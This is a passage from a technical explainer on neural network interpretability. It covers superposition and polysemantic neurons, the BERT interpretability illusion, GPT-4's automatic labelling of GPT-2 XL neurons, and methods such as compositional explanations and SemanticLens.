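C_i = (w_i · w_i)² ÷ sum over all features j of (w_i · w_j)²

Here w_i is the direction that stores feature i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and one that the network ignores has a capacity of 0. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 0.4. The five capacities add up to 2, which is the maximum for two neurons because the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

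Giving more capacity to one feature therefore leaves less for the others. When the loss is as low as possible, a little more capacity would reduce it by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a full dimension, the maximum, if even at that maximum extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this amount. The network ignores a feature if even the first small addition of capacity would reduce the loss by less.

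Features share dimensions only if capacity has diminishing returns. If each addition of capacity to a feature is worth more than the last, the network does best by giving some features full capacity and the rest none. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features with too few neurons. In their model, whether features share dimensions depends on kurtosis, which is high for a quantity that is usually close to zero but occasionally large. For a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, kurtosis is the average of the feature's fourth power. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is higher than that. A feature that is zero nine times in ten, and otherwise equally likely to be √10 or −√10, has a kurtosis of 10.

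Suppose four features with this kurtosis have importances of 3, 1, 1 and 0.2, and the network has two neurons. Their formula gives the first feature a full dimension, the second and third half a dimension each, and the fourth none. If the kurtosis were 3 or less, the first feature and either the second or the third would get a full dimension each, and the network would not represent the others.

Elhage and colleagues found the same three outcomes in their own networks, with sharp transitions between the outcomes. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports a related pattern in small networks with 1,000 features. These networks stored most features either almost fully or hardly at all, and tended to store the more frequent ones better. Changing the weight decay, a training setting that usually penalises large weights, changed the degree of superposition.

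On this account, car detection is useful enough for InceptionV1 to retain, but not useful enough to have a dedicated neuron in the layer after mixed4c. This is plausible for a classifier that has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, but Olah and colleagues do not measure how much the car signal or the dog signal contributes to the network's accuracy.

### Why the neurons' axes matter

Unlike many real layers, the network in the pentagon experiment does not apply ReLU to its two neurons, only to the rebuilt features. Rotating all five directions by the same angle would change neither their inner products nor the network's behavior, so the neurons' responses in the table are one possibility among infinitely many.

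Applying a ReLU to each neuron gives training a reason to line features up with neurons. Suppose two features are at right angles to each other but 45 degrees from the neuron axes. One produces the activations (0.71, 0.71) and the other (−0.71, 0.71). ReLU turns the second into (0, 0.71), which removes part of its signal. If each feature lay along an axis, ReLU would leave both intact.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether this is enough to prevent mixing. They put a ReLU on each of five neurons and trained the network to store ten features. When the features were present at least half the time, each neuron stored one feature, and the network dropped the other five. When they were present 5 to 8 per cent of the time, the network stored eight features and all five neurons were polysemantic. At 4 per cent or less, it stored each feature in a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so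 each feature had its own pair.

A second experiment had the network compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When features were present 30 per cent of the time, every neuron was monosemantic. At 10 per cent, a few were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1 per cent, all were highly polysemantic. At frequencies in between, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic, while others in the same layer stored several features.

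Many of the mixed neurons had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's highest activations would come from the main feature, so its top-activating examples would make it look monosemantic.

### Mixing in a layer with room to spare

Neurons can also become polysemantic when a network has enough of them to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues describe, call this incidental polysemanticity. The weights are random before training, so several features may happen to start closest to the same neuron. Noise, or a training penalty that favours few active neurons, can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

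Such accidents need not be rare. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron on average, even though at least 900 neurons would be unused. Training does not assign features at random, but the calculation shows that having spare neurons does not by itself prevent features from sharing one.

The car circuit shows that the network had separated cars before mixing them with dogs, but an accident of the starting weights could still have brought the two together in the next layer. Comparing networks trained from different random starts would help test this, because purely accidental mixing should combine different features in each network. Elhage and colleagues expect the combinations to be partly repeatable under superposition, because the combinations in their small networks depended on which features occurred together.

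The other alternative is rotation, in which the features' directions stay at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons' axes. Scherlis and colleagues also list rotation as a separate cause of polysemanticity but leave it aside. Rotation is most likely where no ReLU or similar function acts on individual neurons, as in word embeddings, the lists of numbers language models use to represent words. It is a less natural explanation for InceptionV1, because ReLU favors features that line up with the axes.

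Adding neurons to a layer should affect the three causes differently. Superposition should decline, because there is less need for features to share neurons. Accidental collisions should also become less common, but some should remain even when there are more neurons than features. Rotation should be unaffected.

Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into larger numbers of more sparsely connected ones, while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On small logical tasks, this reduced measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, most of all where the neurons had been most heavily mixed. The result suggests that having too few neurons caused some of the mixing and that the mixing lowered accuracy. It does not rule out chance as a cause, since extra neurons also make accidental collisions between features less likely.

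### What causes the mixing in real networks

Nobody knows how much superposition, rotation and accidents of training each contribute in a real network. Shi and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey that these shares "have not been measured" in a trained model. They note that Bereska and Gavves, in an earlier review, also treated the three causes as competing explanations and adopted superposition only as a working hypothesis.

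One simple argument that superposition must be common comes from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, who point out that if a layer represents far more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to several. This is true, but whether it applies to a given layer depends on the number of underlying features, which is unknown for almost every layer of a real network. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect a large number. Language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, whose names probably each make up less than one in a million of the words and word fragments in the training text. A model with information about many such people needs a great many features, nearly all of them absent at any moment. In Elhage and colleagues' small networks, features shared neurons under these conditions.

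They also point out that the proportion of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises in later layers. Late layers represent more specific things, such as floppy ears, which occur less often than the edges that early layers detect. Superposition predicts more mixing when features are rarer. The pattern is suggestive, but they had no measurements of how rare InceptionV1's features are or how many it has, and other things also change from layer to layer.

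Features are easier to count in the last step of a language model, where the model scores every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. If each token counts as a feature, the features usually outnumber the dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that researchers checked the predictions of a small superposition model against this step in openly available models and found that the loss fell with width at nearly the predicted rate. But the comparison did not examine the middle layers, which contain most of the neurons that people try to name, and a matching rate does not establish the cause.

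The current evidence therefore supports superposition as a real effect of training and a likely cause of much polysemanticity in large models. But it does not show that 4e:55, or any other particular neuron, is polysemantic because its layer has fewer neurons than features to represent.

### Why no choice of axes gives every feature a neuron

The cause matters for naming. If the features are only rotated relative to the neurons, turning the axes back gives each feature its own axis. In superposition there are more features than neurons, so no rotation can give every feature its own axis.

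In the pentagon, no rotation of the axes produces even one monosemantic neuron. A neuron has zero response to a feature only if its axis is perpendicular to that feature's direction. In a plane, directions perpendicular to the same axis lie on the same line, and no two of the pentagon's directions do. Each neuron therefore responds to at least four of the five features.

Naming directions instead of neurons helps, because there can be more named directions than neurons. Sparse autoencoders search a layer for such directions. But in the pentagon, a clock or a boat still gives a reading of 0.309 along the car direction. The label "car" correctly describes the direction's strongest responses, but a weak reading could come from a distant car, a clock or a boat.

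## The BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

Researchers often label a neuron after looking only at the examples that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading. They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and found a neuron that seemed to detect questions about songs in one collection of texts, historical events in a second, and something else in a third.

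### Three readings of neuron 221

BERT splits a sentence into tokens and computes an activation vector for each one, including a marker it adds in front of the sentence. Researchers commonly use the marker's vector from the last layer to represent the whole sentence. In the version of BERT that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, this vector has 768 coordinates, which they call neurons. They computed it for 624,712 sentences from four collections.

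| Collection | Sentences | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Open with a date and report a historical event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |
| Random sample of Wikipedia | 203,736 | No examples given |

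Each pattern is convincing by itself. Someone who had only the Quora questions would have no reason to doubt the label "questions about songs".

To find out how common this is, the researchers chose neurons and directions at random and collected the ten sentences that activated each most strongly. They also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators then looked for a pattern in each set, which could be any shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or randomly drawn.

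| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

When annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of almost seven of the ten sentences for neurons and random directions, and five for random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

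These samples are small, and Shi and colleagues point out that the study reports no confidence intervals. A standard calculation gives 95 per cent intervals of roughly 61 to 91 per cent for neurons, 66 to 91 per cent for random directions, and 5 to 31 per cent for random sentences. A neuron's top sentences clearly have more in common than sentences drawn at random, but the study is too small to rule out a moderate difference between neurons and random directions.

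### Why the sentences looked alike

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its BERT vector with high accuracy. The top sentences in a given direction therefore come from a different region of the space in each collection.

The second explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. In a two-dimensional example, questions about songs might cluster around (5, 0), maths around (0, 5), cricket around (−5, 0) and visas around (0, −5). A direction 30 degrees above the first axis gives these clusters average scores of 4.3, 2.5, −4.3 and −2.5. If the clusters are tight, the ten highest-scoring sentences are all about songs. The same is true of every direction within 45 degrees of the first axis, which is a quarter of all directions.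 Almost any direction points towards some cluster, so its top sentences can share a topic even if BERT doesn't use that direction. In a collection with different clusters, the same direction's top sentences will be about something else.

The researchers tested this by comparing each top sentence's similarity to the other top sentences with its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. If a pattern comes from a cluster, the two sets of similarities should overlap. The average overlap score was 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. This is only moderate support for the explanation, because in two of the four collections the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09 and 0.06).

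The third explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 in 25.

A few unusual sentences do not seem to explain the illusion, which persisted when the researchers removed the 1 per cent of Quora questions furthest from the rest, and even when they removed the furthest 10 per cent. The furthest 1 per cent had accounted for 48 per cent of all top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric had been the top sentence for 56 neurons.

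Some of BERT's neurons did carry information that held across collections. For each neuron, the researchers sorted the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7 per cent of neuron-word pairs in a single collection. The researchers found one for 23 to 30 per cent of pairs in each collection. For 1.9 per cent of pairs, the trend appeared in all four collections, which is far more than chance would produce in all four at once. The words were often very common ones, such as "can" and "is". Such a trend is hard to see in a list of ten sentences, which usually have more obvious things in common.

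### What the top ten leave out

Top-activating examples show only a neuron's strongest responses, and only in one dataset. Either limit can make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic. Suppose a neuron activates at 9 for questions about songs, 7 for sentences that open with a date, 5 for sentences in which someone takes something out of a pocket, and 0 for everything else. The next table shows how many sentences of each kind appear in three invented collections of 10,000 sentences each.

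| Kind of sentence | Activation | Question website | Encyclopedia | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song | 9 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Date | 7 | 60 | 300 | 0 |
| Pocket | 5 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Anything else | 0 | 9,800 | 9,680 | 9,920 |
| **Top ten sentences** | | **All songs** | **All dates** | **All pockets** |

A researcher who saw only one of these collections would probably call the neuron monosemantic. The label "songs" came from the question website, but even there, 160 of the 200 sentences that activate the neuron are not about songs. Pooling the three collections wouldn't help, since the top ten sentences would still all be about songs.

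Comparing the collections would reveal the problem, as would sampling at random from all the sentences that activate the neuron. On the question website, a random sample of ten such sentences would include all three kinds about 87 per cent of the time. Detecting rare triggers would take much larger samples. A researcher would need to sample about 150 activating sentences at random to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a trigger that accounted for only 2 per cent of them.

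In real models, too, a neuron's meaning can change with the strength of its activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that the single coordinate that best represented apostrophes in a small language model carried different information at different levels of activation.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing labels on several datasets. Shi and colleagues add that such tests can rule out a label that works in only one dataset, but cannot show that the model uses the labeled direction.

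### Random directions in image networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already found that random directions can look meaningful in image networks. They studied networks that classify handwritten digits, and AlexNet, which classifies photographs. For single neurons and for random directions, they collected the images with the highest values, using only images that the network had not trained on. The digits for one neuron shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The photographs also formed coherent groups in both cases. They concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual neurons.

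They give only example images as evidence, with no count of how often neurons and random directions looked coherent. They also warn that these images do not explain how the network behaves on other inputs.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues later counted how many distinct concepts matched individual units and how many matched random directions. They tested the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, with an earlier version of the overlap score later used to identify the airplane unit. When they rotated the layer's axes at random and scored the new directions, the number of distinct concepts matched fell by 80 per cent, although the rotation lost no information. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports significant drops in two more versions of AlexNet. *Feature Visualization* also found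 that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

These results are compatible because the tests differ in difficulty. A direction can easily produce a few similar images, but it gets a high overlap score only if its strongest responses match the outline of one concept across a whole dataset.

The effect of rotation also seems to depend on whether a ReLU follows the layers. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the rotation test on ResNet-50, an image classifier that applies a ReLU to the output of each block of layers. Rotation again reduced the number of interpretable units. When they trained a version without that ReLU, rotation made no difference. In a third network, which also lacked it, rotation increased the number. Both networks without the ReLU had far fewer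 interpretable units before rotation. These results fit the earlier argument that ReLU encourages features to line up with neurons during training.

BERT does not apply a ReLU or similar function to the individual coordinates of its final vector, so unsurprisingly, these coordinates looked no more meaningful than random directions. Some neurons inside BERT's layers do pass through such a function, and the results for the final vector may not apply to them.

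Coherent top examples are therefore weak evidence for a label, since a random direction would probably have them too. Neurons in general may still be more meaningful than random directions, and a network may use the two differently. Changing the activations can reveal a difference that top examples don't show. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared random directions with directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from a language model. Changes along the learned directions had effects on the model's output that were easier to explain in later layers, while changes along random directions had uninterpretable effects even there.

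### One word with two meanings

A neuron with one meaning can also be mistaken for a polysemantic one. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, consider a neuron that fires for both lenders and riversides. It may combine two unrelated ideas or just respond to the word "bank". Four sentences are enough to tell which.

| Sentence | Neuron for the word "bank" | Neuron for lending | Neuron for lending and rivers |
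|---|---|---|---|
| The bank approved the loan | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| The lender approved the loan | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| We fished from the bank | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| We fished from the riverside | Silent | Silent | Fires |

Someone who tested only the two sentences with "bank" could not tell the first neuron from the third. The first is monosemantic, and the label "the word 'bank'" predicts its behaviour perfectly.

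Ait Hou and Hwa used the same two-by-two design to compare whole layers. They chose 407 nouns and verbs that each have two clearly different senses, from texts in which people had marked the sense of each word. They paired sentences that shared the word and the sense, only the word, only the sense, or neither. For each pair, they compared the activations of the neurons inside a layer at the word's position. They tested nine language models with between 110 million and 70 billion weights, including GPT-2, BERT and LLaMA-2.

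As expected, activations were most similar when both word and sense matched, and least similar when neither did. But activations were more similar for sentences that shared only the word than for sentences that shared only the sense. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

Ait Hou and Hwa express the difference as a ratio:

ratio = (same word only − same sense only) ÷ (same word and sense − neither)

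A ratio of 0 means the word and the sense contribute equally to the similarity, and a ratio of 1 means the word accounts for all of it. If the two contributions add up, the word's share is (1 + ratio) ÷ 2. In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share falls from about 87 to 65 per cent.

These shares are approximate because the contributions do not add up exactly. Ait Hou and Hwa report a discrepancy of less than 0.04 in every model and consider it small. However, the two similarities in LLaMA-2-70B differ by only 0.041, which is almost the same as that limit.

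The word's strong influence in early layers is expected, since "bank" enters the model as the same list of numbers whatever it means. The ratio for GPT-2 is 0.71 when calculated from those numbers alone. Later layers mostly reduce the ratio, but it doesn't reach zero in any of the models.

### Units that do not distinguish senses

The problem also affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to separate mixed features. In autoencoders for GPT-2 and another small model, 18 to 36 per cent of the units that were active for a word responded about equally to both of its senses. An autoencoder with four times as many units did no better.

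A unit that responds equally to both senses of a word does not necessarily track the word. One unit responded this way to 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "win", and was active on 47.5 per cent of inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes word form, but no single word can explain this behaviour. A unit that responded to something common in all kinds of text would give the same result.

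They have better evidence from individual neurons in GPT-2. They looked for neurons that responded reliably to one word and differently to other words, without using any information about word senses. Of these neurons, 67.3 per cent did not distinguish the word's senses, and only 0.1 per cent distinguished them strongly.

Excluding neurons that did not distinguish word senses had small but measurable benefits. Ait Hou and Hwa trained classifiers to identify the sense of a word from GPT-2's activations. Accuracy was 88.3 per cent with all neurons, 89.8 per cent with the quarter that best distinguished senses, and 83.6 per cent with neurons that did not distinguish them. They also used ROME, a method for editing what a model has learned, to change the model's predictions for one sense of a word without changing those for the other. Restricting the edit to neurons that distinguish senses raised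 a selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540 (p = 0.002).

### What this means for measures of superposition

A score that counts every neuron active for two meanings as evidence of superposition will be too high if many of the example inputs share a word. In Ait Hou and Hwa's data, about 57 per cent of the pairs of inputs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word. The sentences were chosen for their ambiguous words, so this figure does not apply to text in general.

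When they corrected a standard score to account for neurons that track words, between 6.5 and 10.4 per cent of GPT-2's supposedly polysemantic neurons no longer counted as polysemantic. They call this a conservative estimate because the correction covers only 50 neurons per word. The remaining neurons still counted as polysemantic, so shared words explain only part of the apparent polysemanticity they measured.

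The overlap between two senses of "bank" is poor evidence for or against superposition, because it would occur whether or not the layer was in superposition. "Contains the word 'bank'" is an underlying feature like any other, so a layer might store it in superposition too.

Sentences that share only a word have more similar activations in these layers than sentences that share only a sense, so cosine distance will tend to place a sentence about a river bank closer to one about a lending bank than to one about a riverside. This can happen even if no neuron is polysemantic. A neuron that tracks the word "bank" has one clear meaning, but it is the wrong one for comparing what the sentences are about.

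## Labelling every neuron of GPT-2 with GPT-4

In May 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a smaller language model. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. It starts from the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, so its labels can miss the neuron's weaker responses, as in the BERT example.

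### Explain, simulate, score

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, each with 6,400 of these neurons. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe how the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, the team picked the five excerpts with its highest activations. They gave these to GPT-4, with each token next to its activation, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to.

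GPT-4 then acted as a simulator. It received the label and new excerpts, without the activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would activate at each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and 0 means they do not track them at all.

The team also had a stricter test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe in their course notes. It replaces the neuron's activations inside GPT-2 with the simulator's predictions and measures how much GPT-2's output changes:

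ablation score = 1 − (change when using the predictions ÷ change when using the neuron's average activation)

The score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the neuron's average. This test needs a lot of computing, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring labels, in case the labels helped GPT-4 predict activations in a way people couldn't follow.

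The score also depends on which excerpts the simulator is given. Most neurons activate rarely, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activations to predict. The team's main alternative was "top-and-random" scoring, which mixes top-activating excerpts with random ones. A second reason for this choice, according to Atkinson and Feucht, is that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple label, and top-and-random scoring tests the method as though that problem had already been solved.

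### How good the labels were

Most labels scored poorly. A summary by OpenAI reports more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6 per cent. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that the labels captured more than half of the variance (a correlation above about 0.71) for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent.

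Explanation scores fell in later layers. Lee and colleagues note that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in early layers, and the average top-and-random score was already down to 0.147 in layer 10. The method also worked worse on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. The drop in later layers resembles the pattern in InceptionV1, where polysemantic neurons become more common with depth. But a late neuron could also score low because it has one meaning that is too abstract for GPT-4 to recognise from five excerpts.

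OpenAI acknowledges that a neuron might be "highly polysemantic", or might represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. A low score fits both explanations equally well. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives an example of the second. Someone who knows little thermodynamics might study a direction that tracks entropy and see it rise both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix. They would probably call it polysemantic.

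GPT-4 may also have missed labels that a person would have found, since OpenAI reports that people wrote better ones. Lee and colleagues tested whether presenting the examples more clearly would help. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, listing the strongest tokens after each excerpt raised the average score for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, all five formats scored between 0.119 and 0.124, so changing the format made little difference.

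People can rate GPT-4's labels highly even when the labels predict neurons' activations poorly. Five members of Lee and colleagues' own team rated labels for neurons that had originally scored above 0.35. They compared each label with a display of the neuron's activations, without knowing which format had produced the label. Labels made with the original format received an average of 4.37 out of 5. In a separate test on neurons chosen by the same rule, activations simulated from such labels had an average correlation of only 0.23 with the real ones. Lee and colleagues had to use a GPT-3.5 model as the simulator, which may explain part of this gap.

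Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easier to label than neurons. They started from a random direction, then repeatedly had GPT-4 label it and adjusted it so that its activations matched the simulator's predictions more closely. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5 per cent of neurons. A high score is expected because the search maximised it, but the result still shows that the layer contains directions that are far easier for GPT-4 to describe than the layer's neurons, as one would expect under either rotation or superposition.

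### A good score for one meaning out of three

The invented neuron from the BERT example activates at 9 for songs, 7 for dates and 5 for pockets. It shows how a label can get a high score while missing most of what activates the neuron. The three collections together contain 30,000 sentences, of which 40 are about songs, 360 start with a date and 200 involve a pocket.

The top five examples are all about songs, so the label is "questions about songs". Suppose the simulator applies it perfectly, predicting the same high activation for every song question and zero for everything else. For simplicity, each sentence counts as one activation.

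| Sentences used for scoring | Score for "questions about songs" |
|---|---|
| Five top examples and five random sentences, with no dates or pockets among the random ones | 1.00 |
| The same, but one random sentence opens with a date | 0.89 |
| All 30,000 sentences | 0.35 |

The label gets a perfect top-and-random score about 91 per cent of the time, because five random sentences rarely include a date or a pocket. Even if one of them starts with a date, the score stays above 0.8. But only 40 of the 600 sentences that activate the neuron fit the label.

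Scoring on random sentences alone would reveal the problem, but only with a large sample. A sample of ten would contain no activation 82 per cent of the time, leaving nothing to correlate.

Top-and-random scoring can also miss the opposite error, a label that is too broad. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001", but the score reveals this only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5 per cent.

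### Testing the best labels

Huang and colleagues therefore tested the labels more directly, using a random sample of 300 that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it, put each one into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron activated. They then searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label. They also checked the test sentences by hand and found that more than 95 per cent were valid.

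The labels had a precision of 0.64, so about a third of the words that fit a label did not activate its neuron. Their recall was 0.50, so half of the text that activated a neuron did not fit its label. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. It was zero when Huang and colleagues paired labels and neurons at random. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries, but activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

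Polysemanticity would produce low recall, since a label for one meaning misses the others. But a label that is too narrow for a monosemantic neuron would too, and Huang and colleagues did not separate the two causes. They also counted any activation above zero, so some of the text the labels missed may have activated the neurons only weakly. Polysemanticity doesn't explain the precision errors, which come from labels that are too broad.

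They next asked whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, they chose tasks that GPT-2 XL could do, such as giving the capital of a country. They picked the neurons whose labels matched the concept most confidently within a layer and swapped in activations from another input, as in the example of the year after 2023. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though number neurons had more.

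Choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant tokens worked much better. In the first layer, the best fifth of neurons by this measure, still more than a thousand, accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect. Even a perfect label for a neuron may therefore be little help in predicting what changing it will do.

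### Automatic labelling since 2023

Automatic labelling has become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimates that labelling 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the openly available model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

Some newer scores also use more than the strongest activations. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, describes one called fuzzing. Fuzzing highlights some tokens in a passage and asks a model whether they should activate the learned feature, given its label. The activating passages come from the whole range of activations, and the others have random tokens highlighted. For the invented neuron, most of the activating sentences would involve dates or pockets, so the label "questions about songs" would score badly.

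The accuracy of labels has improved less than the cost of producing them. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) tested labels from several methods by having a language model write ten texts to fit each label. They scored each label by how often one of these texts activated the labelled feature more than a randomly chosen text did, so a useless label would score 0.5. OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons scored 0.64, and more recent labels by Gur-Arieh and colleagues for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.55. The 95 per cent interval for the second score is 0.46 to 0.64, so those labels may have been no better than chance.

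In January 2026, *NeuronScope* still described single-pass labelling as poorly suited to neurons with several meanings. Its method uses several language-model agents to break a neuron's activations into components, group these by meaning, and revise each label after checking it against the neuron. The paper reports significantly higher correlations than single-pass methods. OpenAI's team had already found in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

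### Labels with "and", "or" and "not"

A neuron with several meanings can have several labels. Mu and Andreas proposed this for image and language models in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), three years before OpenAI's project. They replaced the single best-matching concept with a logical formula, such as "cat face or car".

*CoSy* (2024) describes how the search works for image networks. The search first scores each individual concept by overlap, as Bau and colleagues did, and keeps a few of the best. It then joins each of these to other concepts with "and", "or" or "not", scores the resulting formulas and keeps the best, repeating this step until the formulas reach a set length.

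The earlier neuron activates on exactly 50 cat faces, 30 car fronts and 20 cat legs. Suppose the collection also contains 30 cars seen from behind, with their tail-lights visible, which do not activate it. The list of known concepts has no entry for the front of a car.

| Formula | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| cat face | 50 ÷ 100 = 0.50 |
| cat face or car | 80 ÷ 130 = 0.62 |
| (cat face or car) and not tail-light | 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80 |
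| ((cat face or car) and not tail-light) or cat leg | 100 ÷ 100 = 1.00 |

The "not" lets the label express "front of a car" using concepts that are on the list. It also makes the label precise, which GPT-4's labels often are not. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30 per cent of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to". A label such as "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" also leaves it unclear whether 1995 counts. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language might describe neurons better than English.

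A higher score for a longer formula does not prove that a neuron has several meanings. The search can always keep the shorter formula, so raising the length limit need not lower the best score, and the extra terms may only correct for a poor list of concepts. A long formula can also match poorly, and one of length 10 in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* has an overlap of only 0.093. The search may also miss the best formula by discarding a candidate too early. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that always finds the formula with the highest overlap.

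La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out that the original method considers only a neuron's highest activations, so its formula doesn't explain the rest. They divide the activations into several ranges and find a formula for each. This would work for the invented neuron, whose activations of 9, 7 and 5 each have one meaning. But if a neuron responded equally strongly to songs and dates, both would fall in the same range, and the formula would need an "or".

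Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The formulas for that model refer to things like the presence of a word, a part of speech or an overlap in wording between the two sentences. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, notes that Mu and Andreas did not check whether the formulas reflect how the model works.

### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

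A formula with "or" doesn't specify which meaning produced a particular activation. Dreyer and colleagues' PURE method can identify this by grouping images according to which earlier neurons drove the activation, but people or another method still have to name the groups.

Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the layer just before the output in three versions of ResNet, an image classifier. For ResNet-50, they estimated that a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 neurons were more clearly polysemantic than the rest. One responded to printed letters and orcas, and another to badgers and to hot dogs with ketchup and mustard. Most neurons appeared to be fairly monosemantic, including one that responded to chains and one that responded to seashores.

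They judged the groups by distances in CLIP's space. PURE did better than grouping images by the activations in the neuron's own layer, whether they used two, three, four or five groups. They treated grouping the cropped images with DINOv2, another large image network, as an ideal visual separation, and PURE came close to that result in ResNet-101.

However, researchers have to choose the number of groups. Dreyer and colleagues mostly used two, which could not properly separate the meanings of some neurons that seemed to have three. They also used only the 100 images that activated each neuron most, so PURE would miss any meaning that appears only at weaker activations.

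### A score for polysemanticity

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar idea into two scores. SemanticLens collects images that strongly activate a neuron, crops them to the relevant part, and passes them to a second network such as CLIP, which maps each image to a vector v in its own space.

The first score, clarity, is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of images:

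clarity = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j

For the polysemanticity score, SemanticLens sorts the vectors into two groups, adds up the vectors in each group, and compares the two totals:

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(total of group 1, total of group 2)

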